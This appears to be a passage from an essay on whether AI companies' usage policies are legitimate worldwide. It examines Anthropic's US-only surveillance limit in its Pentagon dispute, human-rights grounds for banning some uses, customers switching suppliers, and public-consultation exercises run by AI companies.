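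The surveillance limit does not protect foreigners abroad. Amodei said at the time that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* likewise allows selected government bodies to use some models for foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping the ban on domestic surveillance. OpenAI draws the same line in its July 2026 principles for national security work, which define mass domestic surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. This definition covers American government surveillance of a Kenyan student while she is in Boston, but not after she returns to Kenya.

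There are decent reasons for drawing the line there. Your own government can arrest you, cut off your benefits or stop you voting, which a foreign one usually can't. A government that watches all its critics may also become impossible to vote out, a risk that spying on another country doesn't pose to democracy at home. Every large state collects foreign intelligence, so a company that refused to help with any of it would probably get no contract, and so would have no say over autonomous weapons either.

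These reasons justify some foreign intelligence work, but not mass surveillance of foreign populations. They are also much less convincing in a war zone, where a foreign government can kill people based on what it has collected. And two allied governments could watch each other's citizens and swap the results without either conducting "domestic" surveillance. A company could allow spying on foreign armies and officials but still refuse to help monitor everyone in a city such as Karachi.

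### How the dispute looked from abroad

The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that British officials were trying to persuade Anthropic to expand in London after its clash with Washington, and that their ideas included listing its shares there. In March, China's defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, had warned that unrestricted military use of AI could give algorithms power over life and death and lead to a world like that of the film *The Terminator*. He was criticising the Pentagon rather than praising Anthropic. Neither response addressed whom the surveillance limit protected, although it did not cover people in Britain or China.

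*The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, an article on the British-owned technology site TechRadar, came closer to the problem by counting people outside America among the losers. Its headline named civilians in conflict zones alongside ordinary people. The article also reports that the Pentagon could get OpenAI's models through Microsoft when OpenAI still banned military use, because Microsoft sold them under different rules. This matters to foreigners because a company's usage policy may not apply to customers who buy its model from another seller.

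In June 2026 Amnesty International, which has its headquarters in London, published a reply in which OpenAI (2026) listed the severe harms its rules forbid, including war crimes, genocide, torture and "mass domestic surveillance". For a reader in London, the word "domestic" limits the last promise to surveillance by the British government and leaves out surveillance by the American one.

Europeans have objected to this distinction before. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, revealed how much data the National Security Agency was collecting from people abroad, and journalists later reported that it had monitored Angela Merkel's phone. Germany and Brazil responded by sponsoring a UN resolution on privacy. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans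 too little protection and no proper way to complain. A European government that accepts an AI model with a limit that protects only Americans is accepting the kind of distinction that the court rejected in American law.

Washington was willing to punish a supplier for keeping limits in a contract. A foreign ministry that uses Claude might also conclude from this that Washington could presumably press the same supplier over limits that protect citizens of other countries, who cannot vote in US elections.

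### Whether one company's list can be legitimate

A rule is legitimate when the people it binds have good reason to accept the rule-maker's right to make it, even if they would have chosen a different rule. A Canadian may think a speed limit is too low and still accept that her province has the right to set it. The case against any worldwide list of acceptable AI uses starts from this idea.

1. People need not accept a rule as legitimate unless they had a fair say in it or it rests on grounds that they could reasonably share.
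2. Reasonable people in different societies disagree about surveillance, sex, political speech and war.
3. A company's list has to take a side in these disagreements.
4. Most people bound by the list had no say in it.
5. Therefore no company's list can be legitimate everywhere.

OpenAI accepts much of this. In its national security principles, it says that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors". In the same document, it lists what it will not support and gives priority to partners who share its values. OpenAI could fairly reply that deciding what to sell is different from governing, since a customer it turns down may still be able to buy from another company. That reply gets weaker as fewer companies sell the most capable models and more of ordinary life depends on them.

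A company that had no list of prohibited uses and sold its models for any lawful use would still be siding with whoever makes the law. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. That is a more realistic aim than neutrality, but it leaves open how much such principles would cover.

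Human rights would justify bans on the worst uses of AI, on grounds that everybody could share. No society has a reasonable case for using AI to plan a genocide or make sexual images of children, so a company needs nobody's permission to refuse. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government does.

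The same minimum counts against Anthropic's limit in the Pentagon dispute, which protects only Americans. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone, not just citizens, from arbitrary interference with their privacy. The United States has ratified the treaty but has long maintained that it doesn't apply outside American territory, a reading that UN human rights bodies reject. Anthropic's limit is closer to the American reading.

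But human rights don't settle most of the entries in the table, and the argument is strongest for those entries. A company can't use human rights to decide whether a candidate may mass-produce leaflets or an adult may flirt with a chatbot. Even on facial recognition, parliaments have to weigh a right to privacy against the safety of a missing child, and those that take both seriously can reach different answers.

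**States and their publics.** A company that tries to respect a society's values usually ends up consulting its government, whose views can differ from the public's. A third of the Chinese respondents in the facial recognition survey did not accept the technology, and the Chinese police have not asked for their consent. Chinese respondents in Ge and her colleagues' survey cared more about connecting with AI, yet in December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed strict rules for chatbots that act like people, including a reminder to take a break after two hours.

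The claim that the people bound by a rule had no say in it applies to many governments' rules too. When Anthropic refuses to help a government find posts to censor, it overrides the government, but probably not the people who wrote the posts. This is a good defence of the ban on censorship, but it is much weaker when the government is a democracy. Germany's elected parliament passed strict laws on hate speech. A German regulator may need to find illegal posts among millions, and Anthropic makes no distinction between this regulator and the Chinese one.

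Customers who dislike one company's rules can often switch to another model. A novelist who wants explicit scenes can leave Claude, and a ministry that doesn't trust American suppliers can download an open model or, like the French armed forces, sign with Mistral. People who can leave easily have less to complain about. But the choice is limited, because the best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones and many organisations can't afford to run their own.

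The bigger problem is that only customers can choose a supplier. A person whose face is recorded by a police camera has no say in which software the police use. If every customer can easily find a more permissive supplier, a company's strict list protects almost nobody. The Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI within hours of dropping Anthropic. Customers' freedom to switch makes a company's list fairer to them but less useful to everyone else, so limits on surveillance and weapons need to come from laws or treaties that bind all suppliers. For erotic chat or campaign leaflets, where the user is usually the person most affected, a choice of models may be good enough.

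### Asking people what they want

Several companies have tried to give the public some say in how models behave.

| When reported | Company | Whom it consulted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | About 1,000 Americans, who proposed and voted on principles for a model |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Ten teams, with grants of $100,000 each, to try out ways of gathering public input |
| April 2024 | Meta | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how chatbots should behave |
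| August 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked possible answers to contentious requests |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | About 81,000 of its users in 159 countries, interviewed by Claude |

The 2023 exercise had the most direct effect on a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, turned the votes into a constitution and trained a small experimental model on it. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself. The model was as capable as the ordinary version and showed less bias in tests. But all the voters lived in the United States, so the exercise did nothing for the people abroad with the strongest complaint.

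OpenAI's 2025 study was more international. The company changed parts of its Model Spec that participants disagreed with, but rejected some of their other suggestions, including one to allow political content tailored to particular groups. Its reason, the risk of mass persuasion, was sensible, but OpenAI still made the final decision. The study's thousand participants came from 19 countries, an average of about 53 per country, which is too few to represent any one country. Even a perfectly random sample of 53 has a margin of error of around 13 percentage points.

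Anthropic's interviews solved the problem of size and reached people in 70 languages, but they covered only people who already used Claude. They left out people who avoid AI and non-users who were refused a loan by an Anthropic customer. The interviewer also asked what people hoped for and feared from AI, which is useful to know but isn't the same as asking what Anthropic should forbid.

None of these exercises bound the company. Users have had more influence by complaining, as they did when Anthropic loosened its rules on political content, and a government with a large contract has had even more. OpenAI plans to develop its national security principles through individual decisions, as common-law courts develop case law. It promises to share its precedents "with the company", whereas courts publish their judgments so that people can find out what the law is and argue about it.
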